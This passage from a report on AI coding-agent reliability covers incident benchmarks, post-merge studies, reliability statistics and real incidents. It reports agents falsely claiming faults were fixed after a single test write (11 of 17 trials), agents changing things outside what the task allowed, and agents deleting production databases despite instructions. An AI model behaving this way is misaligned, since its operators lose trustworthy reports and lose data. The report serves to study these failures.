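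Agents did much worse on 13 problems involving kinds of failure that older benchmarks lack. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the 13. Codex's rates were 57.8% and 15.4%. The rates for the 13 are rough because there are so few problems, and Claude Code did better on them with noise than without it.

One of the new problems is an intermittent fault, in which a disk occasionally fails to return data. Stratus and Claude Code never diagnosed it; they blamed the application's error handling every time and never proposed checking the disk. Another is a *metastable failure*, in which a service stays overloaded after the original trouble has passed. In this problem, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retry up to 30 times. A brief slowdown makes every request time out, and the retries keep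 the service too busy to recover. The agents usually found the bad retry settings, but no agent identified both the settings and the shortage of computing power that set off the collapse in problems of this kind.

### Repairs that have to last

Fu and colleagues set a stricter standard for repairs. Their benchmark has 20 tasks in three applications: a business-management system, an online shop and an imitation of the workplace chat service Slack. Each agent has an hour to find and repair the injected faults, and the repair must pass two checks:

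1. **Outcome.** The service handles fresh traffic for three minutes, with normal speed and few errors.
2. **Safety.** The repair survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The agent must also have left protected data intact and changed only what the task allows.

If the double charge were one of the tasks, an agent could pass by putting a lock around the invoice status, but it would fail if it stopped the double charges by emptying the queue or switching off billing.

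The team ran 3,000 trials with ten models at every available level of reasoning effort. The best combination passed 64.3% of the time. The table averages each model's results over its effort levels and adds pass^5, for five passes in a row:

| Model | Pass rate | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 10.4% |
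| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 9.3% |

The team also classified the failures. One failed trial can appear in several rows:

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| A fault or the damage it had done was still there | 809 |
| The repair didn't survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger | 782 |
| The agent finished before the service had recovered | 756 |
| The agent changed something it wasn't allowed to change | 448 |
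| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

In 55% of the trials, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. About half of the failures among them occurred only because the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a backlog was still clearing, and sometimes the agent hadn't cleaned up duplicate or inconsistent records left by the fault. The double charge would leave similar damage, because a lock prevents new double charges but doesn't refund customers who have already paid twice.

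Most of the others failed the safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after fixing the problem. Among the eight models with five effort levels, more reasoning raised the pass rate only from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, at more than twice the cost.

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues changed one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Each time, it had made a test write that succeeded just before the fault came back. Without the hidden process, all 17 agents fixed the fault and reported this correctly.

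Unsafe repairs also appear in other benchmarks. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios in DBA-Bench, which uses live PostgreSQL databases, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. In another benchmark, R2Act, models proposed an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

### Sixty faults in an hour

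A team that runs a live service often has to deal with several problems at once, without being told how to separate them. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults over an hour, with roughly six active at any time. Some were faulty code changes that had passed the service's unit tests, much like the change that added the second billing worker. The agent received a stream of alerts and had to work out which ones came from the same fault.

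The best of the ten systems scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. None repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The system that reached 2.4% follows fixed rules and uses no language model, and it had the second-best score. As faults accumulated, agents wrote many more incident reports but took few additional actions.

The agents worked under tight limits on time and money. Each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, and the agents ran once every two minutes for at most 110 seconds. The models were Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a budget of under $8 per run. A stronger model with more time would presumably repair more. In shorter runs with five faults, one of the simpler agents handled 16.7% of the faults from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, though the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

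### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. DDBench and SREGym tested models from early 2026 or before, while Incident-Arena includes several that were new in the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0% of its Incident-Arena trials, a large improvement on the 35.7% its predecessor, Opus 5, passed. GPT-6 Sol was only two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Incident-Arena did not include Fable 5.2.

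Diagnosis alone also remains hard for the newest models. In Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* (2026), models must reconstruct how a failure spread from service to service, using records of the failure. In October, the top pass rate was 65%, and GPT-6 Astra led the ranking. Edge Delta sells monitoring software and used only 17 scenarios, so this is weaker evidence than Incident-Arena.

Scores may soon rise faster, because developers now have more of these failures to train agents on. *DiagDBench* (2026), a set of database problems published in November, has 6,940 training tasks and 454 test cases. The agents tested on it showed persistent limitations.

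### Harder to fix or only harder to package

DDBench suggests that these failures are harder for agents to fix than ordinary bugs, as well as hard to package as stable tests. It packages all its bugs in the same way, and given only the symptom, the models fixed 67.9% of the single-process bugs but 31.0% of those that span processes and depend on timing or coordination. The groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the fix, but the gap is large. Human administrators repaired nearly all the failures in DBA-Bench, so the database tasks, at least, aren't impossible.

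The low scores overstate how hard a typical failure is, because Fu and colleagues designed their tasks to target known weaknesses of leading models, and Clark and colleagues set out to make existing tests harder. Most faults in Incident-Arena are wrong settings rather than bugs in the code, so its results are more relevant to an agent that runs the billing service than to one that writes patches for it.

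The main difficulty for agents seems to be a lack of information about what went wrong, rather than the bugs' dependence on timing. Intermittent failures often leave little of this information. Without added evidence, the models fixed DDBench's hardest concurrency bugs about as often as its other hardest bugs, and with evidence they fixed far more of them. In SWE-sweep, agents also fixed many more bugs once they had the issue reports.

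These benchmarks are still limited to faults that show up reliably within a short test. Incident-Arena's billing company sends about 21 invoices in three minutes. If a bug double-charged one invoice in 10,000 and an agent's repair did nothing, the benchmark's outcome check would have about a 0.2% chance of detecting a double charge. None of these benchmarks measures how well agents handle failures that rare.

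### How well a public score predicts these results

A public score gives a rough idea of which models will do better on these failures. Among the six models Yan and colleagues compared, the rankings on SWE-bench Verified and DDBench are fairly close, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical rankings). Opus 4.6 came first on both, and GLM 4.7 came last.

Among the leading models, the match depends on the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for four models that also took part in Incident-Arena. Terminal-Bench consists of varied work on a command line:

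| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Incident-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% | 35.7% |

Opus 5 scores six points higher than Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE but eight points lower on Incident-Arena. Terminal-Bench results match Incident-Arena results better than DeepSWE results do, perhaps because running a service also involves a lot of command-line work. But Opus 5 is well ahead of Sol on Terminal-Bench, while the two are about even on Incident-Arena. Four models are too few to establish which public benchmark best predicts Incident-Arena results.

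No public benchmark score shows how often AI agents succeed on concurrency, distributed-system and live-service failures in proprietary software. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solve more than 96% of SWE-bench Verified but little more than a third of Incident-Arena.

Even a model's average on Incident-Arena can be a poor guide to how it handles a particular kind of failure. In one task, sending messages becomes very slow and then storage slows down too. Opus 5.5 passed 87% of its trials on this task, and GPT-6 Astra passed none. In another task, where messages fail to send during a compliance window, Astra passed 87% and Opus 5.5 only 20%. Astra has the higher average but would be the worse choice for a company whose outages resemble the first task.

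## What records of deployed changes show

Benchmarks such as Incident-Arena use faults that researchers chose. Several studies published in 2026 instead use records from real projects to follow agents' changes for weeks or months after developers accept them. In the most careful comparison, agents' changes needed follow-up fixes more often than people's. Developers generally reverted AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones, or less often. But none of the studies counts rare, intermittent failures separately, and their methods would miss many of them.

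### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Somebody usually has to accept a change before it reaches production. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real pull requests. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. They came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

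Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than resolve rates. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

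The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Weak tests let through patches with the first two problems. But a poorly written patch may never harm a customer, so the share of patches rejected doesn't show how many are dangerous. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

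The agents had one attempt and, unlike human developers, couldn't respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and current models may do better. The maintainers also judged each patch by reading it, without running any tests, so the study can't show how often accepted patches fail later.

### Fixes and reverts after merging

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests to popular GitHub projects from people and from five coding agents. They counted a later change as a fix only if it came within 30 days, edited at least one of the same files and corrected a problem that the original change had introduced. A language model judged the last condition, after the team had checked the model's judgements against those of human reviewers.

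By this measure, 3.7% of the agents' merged changes needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). A looser measure that counted any later fix in one of the same files would include about 21% of the agents' changes, but most of those fixes corrected something else.

Other studies found smaller differences or the opposite result. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, in the 90 days after merging. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for AI-written commits and compared how often developers reverted them. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counts potential breaking changes, which could stop other code from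 working:

| Source | Outcome | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days (Codex) | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days (Devin) | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Revert (Claude Code) | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Revert (OpenHands) | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | Potential breaking change | 3.5% | 7.4% |

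The revert rates differ so much partly because the studies define a revert differently. Kraishan checked the file that each pull request changed most and flagged later commits whose messages looked like reverts. Some of those commits may have undone a different change to the same file, which would inflate the rates. The comparison with people is also uneven, because all the human changes came from 810 repositories, while most of the agents' changes came from other repositories. Codex's low rate may therefore reflect where developers use Codex as much as the code it writes.

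Khosravani and Mockus also looked at which commit came just before a human bug fix in the same file. Claude Code wrote that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. The measure leaves out fixes written by agents, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that AI-written code causes fewer bugs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent, so a count of human fixes probably misses most of them.

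### Google's records of AI-written C++

The best evidence from a proprietary codebase comes from Google. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, studied 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026. Google's tools record which parts of the code AI wrote as developers work, so the team didn't have to infer AI authorship from bot accounts or commit messages. Over that year, the AI-written share of new code rose from 29% to 69%.

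AI-written C++ changes failed to build and triggered sanitizer reports about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but Google reverted them only about 0.9 times as often. Tests and reviewers evidently caught many of the extra problems before release. Reviewers also left 1.9 times as many comments that an author had to resolve before merging. A company with weaker tests or less careful review might have a higher revert rate.

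Static analysis tools, which check code without running it, gave about as many concurrency warnings per line for AI-written code as for human code. This is mildly reassuring, but such tools detect only certain patterns and can easily miss a race between two services. Tran and colleagues don't report how many of the sanitizer findings were data races.

The comparisons of build failures, sanitizer findings and reverts don't adjust for differences between the changes. The typical AI-written change had 89 lines, compared with 33, so more lines could contain mistakes. Tran and colleagues also published ratios rather than failure rates, so another company can't use the results to estimate how many incidents to expect.

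### Who wrote the code and who chose the task

Outside companies like Google, researchers often have trouble telling whether AI wrote a change. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods, but searching for Claude Code's bot account found only 3.3% of them. Undetected AI-written code ends up in the human comparison group, which makes the two groups look more alike. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) adds that people and AI often write parts of the same change and developers don't always disclose their use of AI.

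Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent. If they keep the delicate work for themselves, agents will have fewer serious failures for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. Teams that adopt agents early may have better tests, or be more willing to take risks.

Changes in developers' workload can also distort the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-labelled change. They were also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, and the data don't show that they spent a larger share of their time fixing bugs.

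These records can miss a failure like the double charge. Suppose an agent adds the second billing worker, customers complain five weeks later, and a developer then adds a database rule that forbids a second charge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would not count the rule as a fix, because it came after 30 days and changed a different file. Nobody reverted the agent's change, so it wouldn't appear in the revert rates either and would be recorded as a successful merge.

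### Incidents at Replit, Amazon and Microsoft

In some of the best-known incidents, the agent itself took the destructive action. In July 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, a company that offers software development tools, deleted a production database despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of an agent that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in deployment. In 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

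In both cases, the agent did the damage while it worked rather than through a latent bug that depended on timing, although another run might have gone differently. A SWE-bench task couldn't have shown this kind of harm, because the agent works in a disposable container and the tests grade only its patch. Incident-Arena comes closer, since an agent fails if it damages protected data. But if an agent deleted a database once in 1,000 tasks, a few trials per task would probably miss it. An average can also hide rare catastrophes, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score.

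Amazon gives a different explanation for an interruption to one of its cloud services that involved its coding agent, Kiro. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it says can cause incidents with any developer tool. It has since required peer review for access to production systems. A coding benchmark wouldn't normally reveal this problem, because the benchmark's builders, not the company deploying the agent, set the agent's permissions.

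Amazon's online shop also had several outages in early 2026, and accounts of their cause differ. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A public benchmark is unlikely to include a mistake like this, which depends on a company's own outdated documents. Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the failure was intermittent.

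The incident most like the double charge happened on November 13, 2026, when Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed for businesses around the world. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the company's initial report. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for the servers that handle incoming traffic, with a bug that made them lock up under a certain type of load. The bug was in production for more than three months before it caused trouble. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved.

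The July fix would probably have passed a benchmark test that checked only whether it solved the original problem. A load test could have exposed the bug, but only if somebody had thought to create that type of load. Even Kraishan's 90-day window would have closed before the outage.

AI can also contribute to outages without writing any code. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026, banks and the US National Security Agency blamed several outages on rushed patches for security flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some of these patches caused system failures. These reports are evidence about the pressure on IT teams, but they don't show that AI-written patches are less reliable.

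No operator in these cases named a latent bug in AI-written code as the cause. This is weak evidence that such bugs are rare, because companies publish few detailed incident reports, have reasons not to blame their own AI tools, and may not know whether AI wrote the faulty line.

Surveys suggest that such failures are common, but their results are hard to interpret. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations had experienced outages because of AI-written code. That could be true even if very few changes cause outages. If one AI-written change in 1,000 caused an outage, a company that merged 1,600 such changes would have about an 80% chance of at least one outage. The same would be true of human-written changes with that failure rate. Some surveys also come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.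 Qodo, for example, sells code review tools, and its survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, *The AI Coding Paradox*, covers incidents caused by AI-written code.

### Benchmark scores and real outcomes

If models with higher benchmark scores reliably caused fewer production failures, a company could use the scores to estimate its risk even though the benchmarks leave out rare bugs. The closest test of this so far is *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). In June 2026, just after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive made it unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua could therefore compare the same developers with and without the higher-scoring model.

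Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with a control group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. He estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five model upgrades and found no significant improvement in merge rates or failed automated checks.

This is good evidence that a large gain on a benchmark doesn't necessarily change how much work developers accept. Hua suggests that people mostly give agents tasks that the older models could already do. But the study provides little evidence about the quality of the accepted code, because developers merged over 90% of their pull requests even before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of about 2,000, the developers who opened the pull requests made 95% of the merges themselves.

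The study can't show whether Fable 5 caused fewer production failures either. Developers reverted 0.3% of each model's merged changes within 30 days, but that was only 17 reverts among 5,878 changes in total. A study would need roughly 16,000 merged changes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that halved this rate. Serious incidents are presumably rarer than reverts, so a study of them would need even more changes.

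Resolve rates can also hide differences in how much damage patches do. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, gave a small open model 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks under three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Resolve rate | Previously passing tests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 6.1% |
| Write tests first | 31% | 9.9% |
| Write tests first, with a map of the relevant tests | 29% | 1.8% |

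The resolve rates were nearly the same in all three groups, but the share of broken tests varied more than fivefold. A few very bad patches account for much of this difference. One patch caused 322 of the 562 broken tests under the standard instructions, and the share of patches that broke at least one test only ranged from 30% to 33% across the groups. Still, the example shows that SWE-bench results already contain information about the severity of failures that the main score leaves out.

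Studies of other AI coding tools compare benchmark scores with real use more directly, but the results are mixed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares internal test scores with live experiments on a tool that suggests edits as developers type. One set of must-pass checks had correlations of only about 0.1 with how often users accepted suggestions, though this is based on just nine experiments. In another internal test, higher rejection rates were associated with more dismissed suggestions in real use. The paper doesn't claim that any of these tests can predict how a new model will perform.

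*CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranked code review tools on 50 fixed pull requests and, separately, on how developers responded to their comments in real projects. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that are worthwhile, with a rank correlation of 0.69. They did not agree on a score that also counts the problems a tool misses, where the correlation was −0.05. Missed problems would matter to a company that wants a reviewer to catch race conditions.

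No published study appears to relate coding benchmark scores to rates of production failure. Such a study would test whether companies can use a public score to judge how risky an agent is. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) calls for evidence on what benchmark scores predict.

Such a study would have to record which model wrote each change, follow the changes for many months and count failures by severity. Google already has much of this data. But Tran and colleagues pooled all the models and tools that Google used during the year, so their results can't show whether code from higher-scoring models failed less often.

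## How much testing it takes to bound a rare failure

A company that can't work out its risk from a public score can try to measure it by giving an agent tasks from its own work and counting the harmful changes. But ruling out rare harm takes a great many tasks. Suppose the billing company's agents make 20,000 changes a year. If the company tests an agent on 500 tasks and finds no harmful changes, the agent could still make 120 harmful changes a year.

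### Operational profiles and failure on demand

How often a system fails depends on what people ask of it, so reliability engineers start from an *operational profile*. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines this as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". The profile gives the probability of each request, or *demand*, together with the conditions that come with it, such as heavy load.

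The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that the next demand from this profile ends in failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over every possible demand x:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the probability of demand x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that demand and 0 if it doesn't. An AI agent may fail on one attempt at a demand and succeed on the next, so for an agent, F(x) is better defined as the probability that it fails on that demand.

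The company has to decide what counts as a demand. For the billing service it is one invoice, and the race condition gives a PFD of 1 in 10,000. For the agent it is one change request, and a failure is a change that goes on to harm customers. With some invented numbers, the agent's PFD might look like this:

| Kind of change | Share of requests | Chance of harm | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
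| Wording and layout | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary business rules | 35% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.035% |
| Queue, workers and payments | 5% | 1 in 50 | 0.1% |

The total is 0.135%, or 27 harmful changes in 20,000. If another company used the same agent but only 1% of its requests involved queues and payments and 39% involved business rules, its PFD would be 0.059%, or about 12 harmful changes in 20,000.

Nobody knows in advance which demands will trigger a fault, so it makes sense to give a program a probability of failure even though a fault is either in the code or not. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* adds that failures that are hard to reproduce make a probabilistic approach even more necessary.

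### Why a bug count is not a failure rate

Zhao distinguishes *debug testing*, which looks for failures so that developers can fix the faults behind them, from *acceptance testing*, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. Debug testing is like a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner finds hard, and acceptance testing is like the driving exam.

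Most methods for catching race conditions are forms of debug testing. A random scheduler such as PCT triggers the double charge in at least one run in 80, while in production the double charge affects only one invoice in 10,000. The test is useful because it fails much more often than the real service, but that also means its failure rate can't be used as an estimate of the service's. Zhao considers benchmarks of deliberately difficult tasks closer to debug testing too.

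Counting bugs doesn't give a failure rate either. In data Edward Adams published in 1984 on nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, on average. In Zhao's example, fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. So when GPT-5.6 Sol fixed about 190 known bugs in SWE-sweep, the effect on users could have been large or close to nothing, depending on which bugs they were.

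Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so testing brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Adams's data suggest that, for some large systems, a fix eventually becomes as likely to make the software worse as better.

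### The rule of three

Acceptance testing for rare harm will often find no failures at all, and the company then needs to know how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose each task ends in harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N tasks in a row are clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

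(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the same calculation used to confirm a fix, solved for the failure rate instead of the number of runs.

| Clean tasks | 95% upper bound | Harmful changes in 20,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 120 |
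| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

After 500 clean tasks, the company can't rule out 120 harmful changes, because an agent that fails often enough to cause that many would still get through 500 tasks cleanly about one time in twenty. But the company shouldn't expect 120, since the bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate could be zero.

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 4.7/N with one harmful change among N tasks, and about 6.3/N with two. For 500 tasks, these bounds are 0.95% and 1.3%.

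Running an agent 30,000 times is affordable. At the $1.29 per task that Vals AI measured for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, the runs would cost about $39,000, though real tasks may well cost more. Finding 30,000 suitable tasks is much harder. The startup set in SWE-Bench Pro has 276 tasks, and Meta's Harvest has 132. Even if an agent made no harmful changes on the startup tasks, the upper bound on its rate of harmful changes would be 1.1%.

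Each task also needs a test that would detect the harm. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that double-charges one invoice in 10,000, the company would have to send about 30,000 invoices through the changed code. Doing this for 30,000 changes would take 900 million test invoices, almost 250 years of the company's normal traffic. Tests that control timing need far fewer runs, but only for the kinds of fault they are built to expose.

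### Limits for very reliable systems

Aircraft and nuclear plant engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no previous knowledge of a system should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

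t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again. An observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without a failure before the odds of another billion were even. The same reasoning applies to changes. After 500 changes without a failure, the billing company would have a 50% chance of another 500 and only about a 2.4% chance of a year of 20,000 changes without one.

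NASA's Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating test times. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. One copy would take over a million years to fail on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed didn't help. In one example, the trend implied that 23 bugs had to be fixed before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

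They did find an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They set this case aside because real-time control systems rarely work like that, but it is somewhat closer to the situation of the billing company, whose agents make about 55 changes a day. If each test took an hour, 100 machines could run 30,000 tests in under two weeks.

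These arguments don't rule out a bound of 1 in 10,000 changes, but they suggest that it is an ambitious target. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software had a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

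### What other evidence can add

The formula above assumes that the assessor knows nothing about the system before testing, which is rarely true. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor combine test results with earlier evidence, such as the system's design or the record of similar products.

Combining test results with earlier evidence can help a lot if that evidence is strong. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of an agent's changes cause harm, but has no idea how often they do if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, the chance that the next change causes harm is just over 1%, because the agent might fail every time. But 500 tasks without harm would almost rule out an agent that fails often. The worst-case chance would then fall to about 1 in 57,000, far lower than the bound from the 500 tasks alone.

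The weak point is the engineer's 99%. Littlewood and Strigini, who use Bayesian methods themselves, give the example of someone who needs a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that a development method's good record justifies such confidence. If the method has met its target on all n previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes in five projects.

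Later researchers have looked for cautious ways to use expert judgement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) accepts that experts can rarely be certain about reliability and includes their doubt in the claim. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* studies arguments that give some probability to a program having no faults, and suggests that very conservative results can warn readers about less rigorous claims.

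Mathematical proof could provide some of the missing confidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries suggest that this is changing, at least for properties such as memory safety in single-threaded programs.

### How the calculation goes wrong

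The rule of three works only if the sample is representative, and test sets often leave out the risky work. Suppose 10% of the company's requests involve the queue and one in ten of those changes causes harm, so the overall rate is 1%. If the 500 test tasks include no queue work, the agent may pass them all, and the company will wrongly conclude that the rate is below 0.6%. Benchmarks that exclude multi-service systems and unstable tests have the same problem. A company can deliberately test more of the risky work if it reweights the results afterwards.

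The oracle may also miss failures. If it catches only a fraction s of the harmful changes, the bound becomes 3/(N × s). With 500 clean tasks, an oracle that catches half of them raises the bound from 0.6% to 1.2%. A test that sends ten invoices through the changed code has a 0.1% chance of catching the double charge. The bound is then 3/(500 × 0.001), or 600%, so 500 clean tasks place no limit on how often the agent introduces this fault.

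Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one. If the company reaches 500 trials by running 50 tasks ten times each, and the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the company effectively has 50 trials and a bound of 6%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeated answers to one prompt as independent trials, but warns that shared server conditions could correlate them and make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

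Finally, the evidence applies to one version of the agent. For Zhao, a version includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can retrieve and the way requests reach it. If the company relied on its own production record, it would need 18 months to collect 30,000 changes, but Anthropic moved from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 within about two months in autumn 2026. Results from the old model may still be useful evidence about the new one, but the company would have to justify how much weight it gives them.

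### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao concludes that reliability is a property of a service used by specified users, not of a model alone, and proposes supplementing general scores with a precise claim about the intended use. In one example, a company accepts an AI customer-support service only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures in billing-dispute conversations is below 2.5%. Serious failures could include giving materially wrong advice about a bill or telling the customer that an unresolved problem has been solved. By the exact version of the rule of three, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough, provided they came from the company's own mix of customers.

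Users also phrase the same request differently. One developer might write "invoices take too long to process" and another "speed up billing". Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. Testing a single wording can therefore miss failures that users will encounter.

Benchmarks can still contribute to such a claim if their tasks match the intended use, or if someone can justify the connection. Zhao's article is a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated the whole procedure.

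*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a statistical model that defines reliability as the probability that a language model completes the next n tasks from a given operational profile without a failure. This measure is stricter than the failure rate. An agent that makes a harmful change once in 10,000 changes on average would have only a 14% chance of completing 20,000 changes without a harmful one.

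The model estimates reliability in three steps:

1. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in Python also inform the estimate for C++, which helps where data are scarce, but they don't affect the estimate for law.
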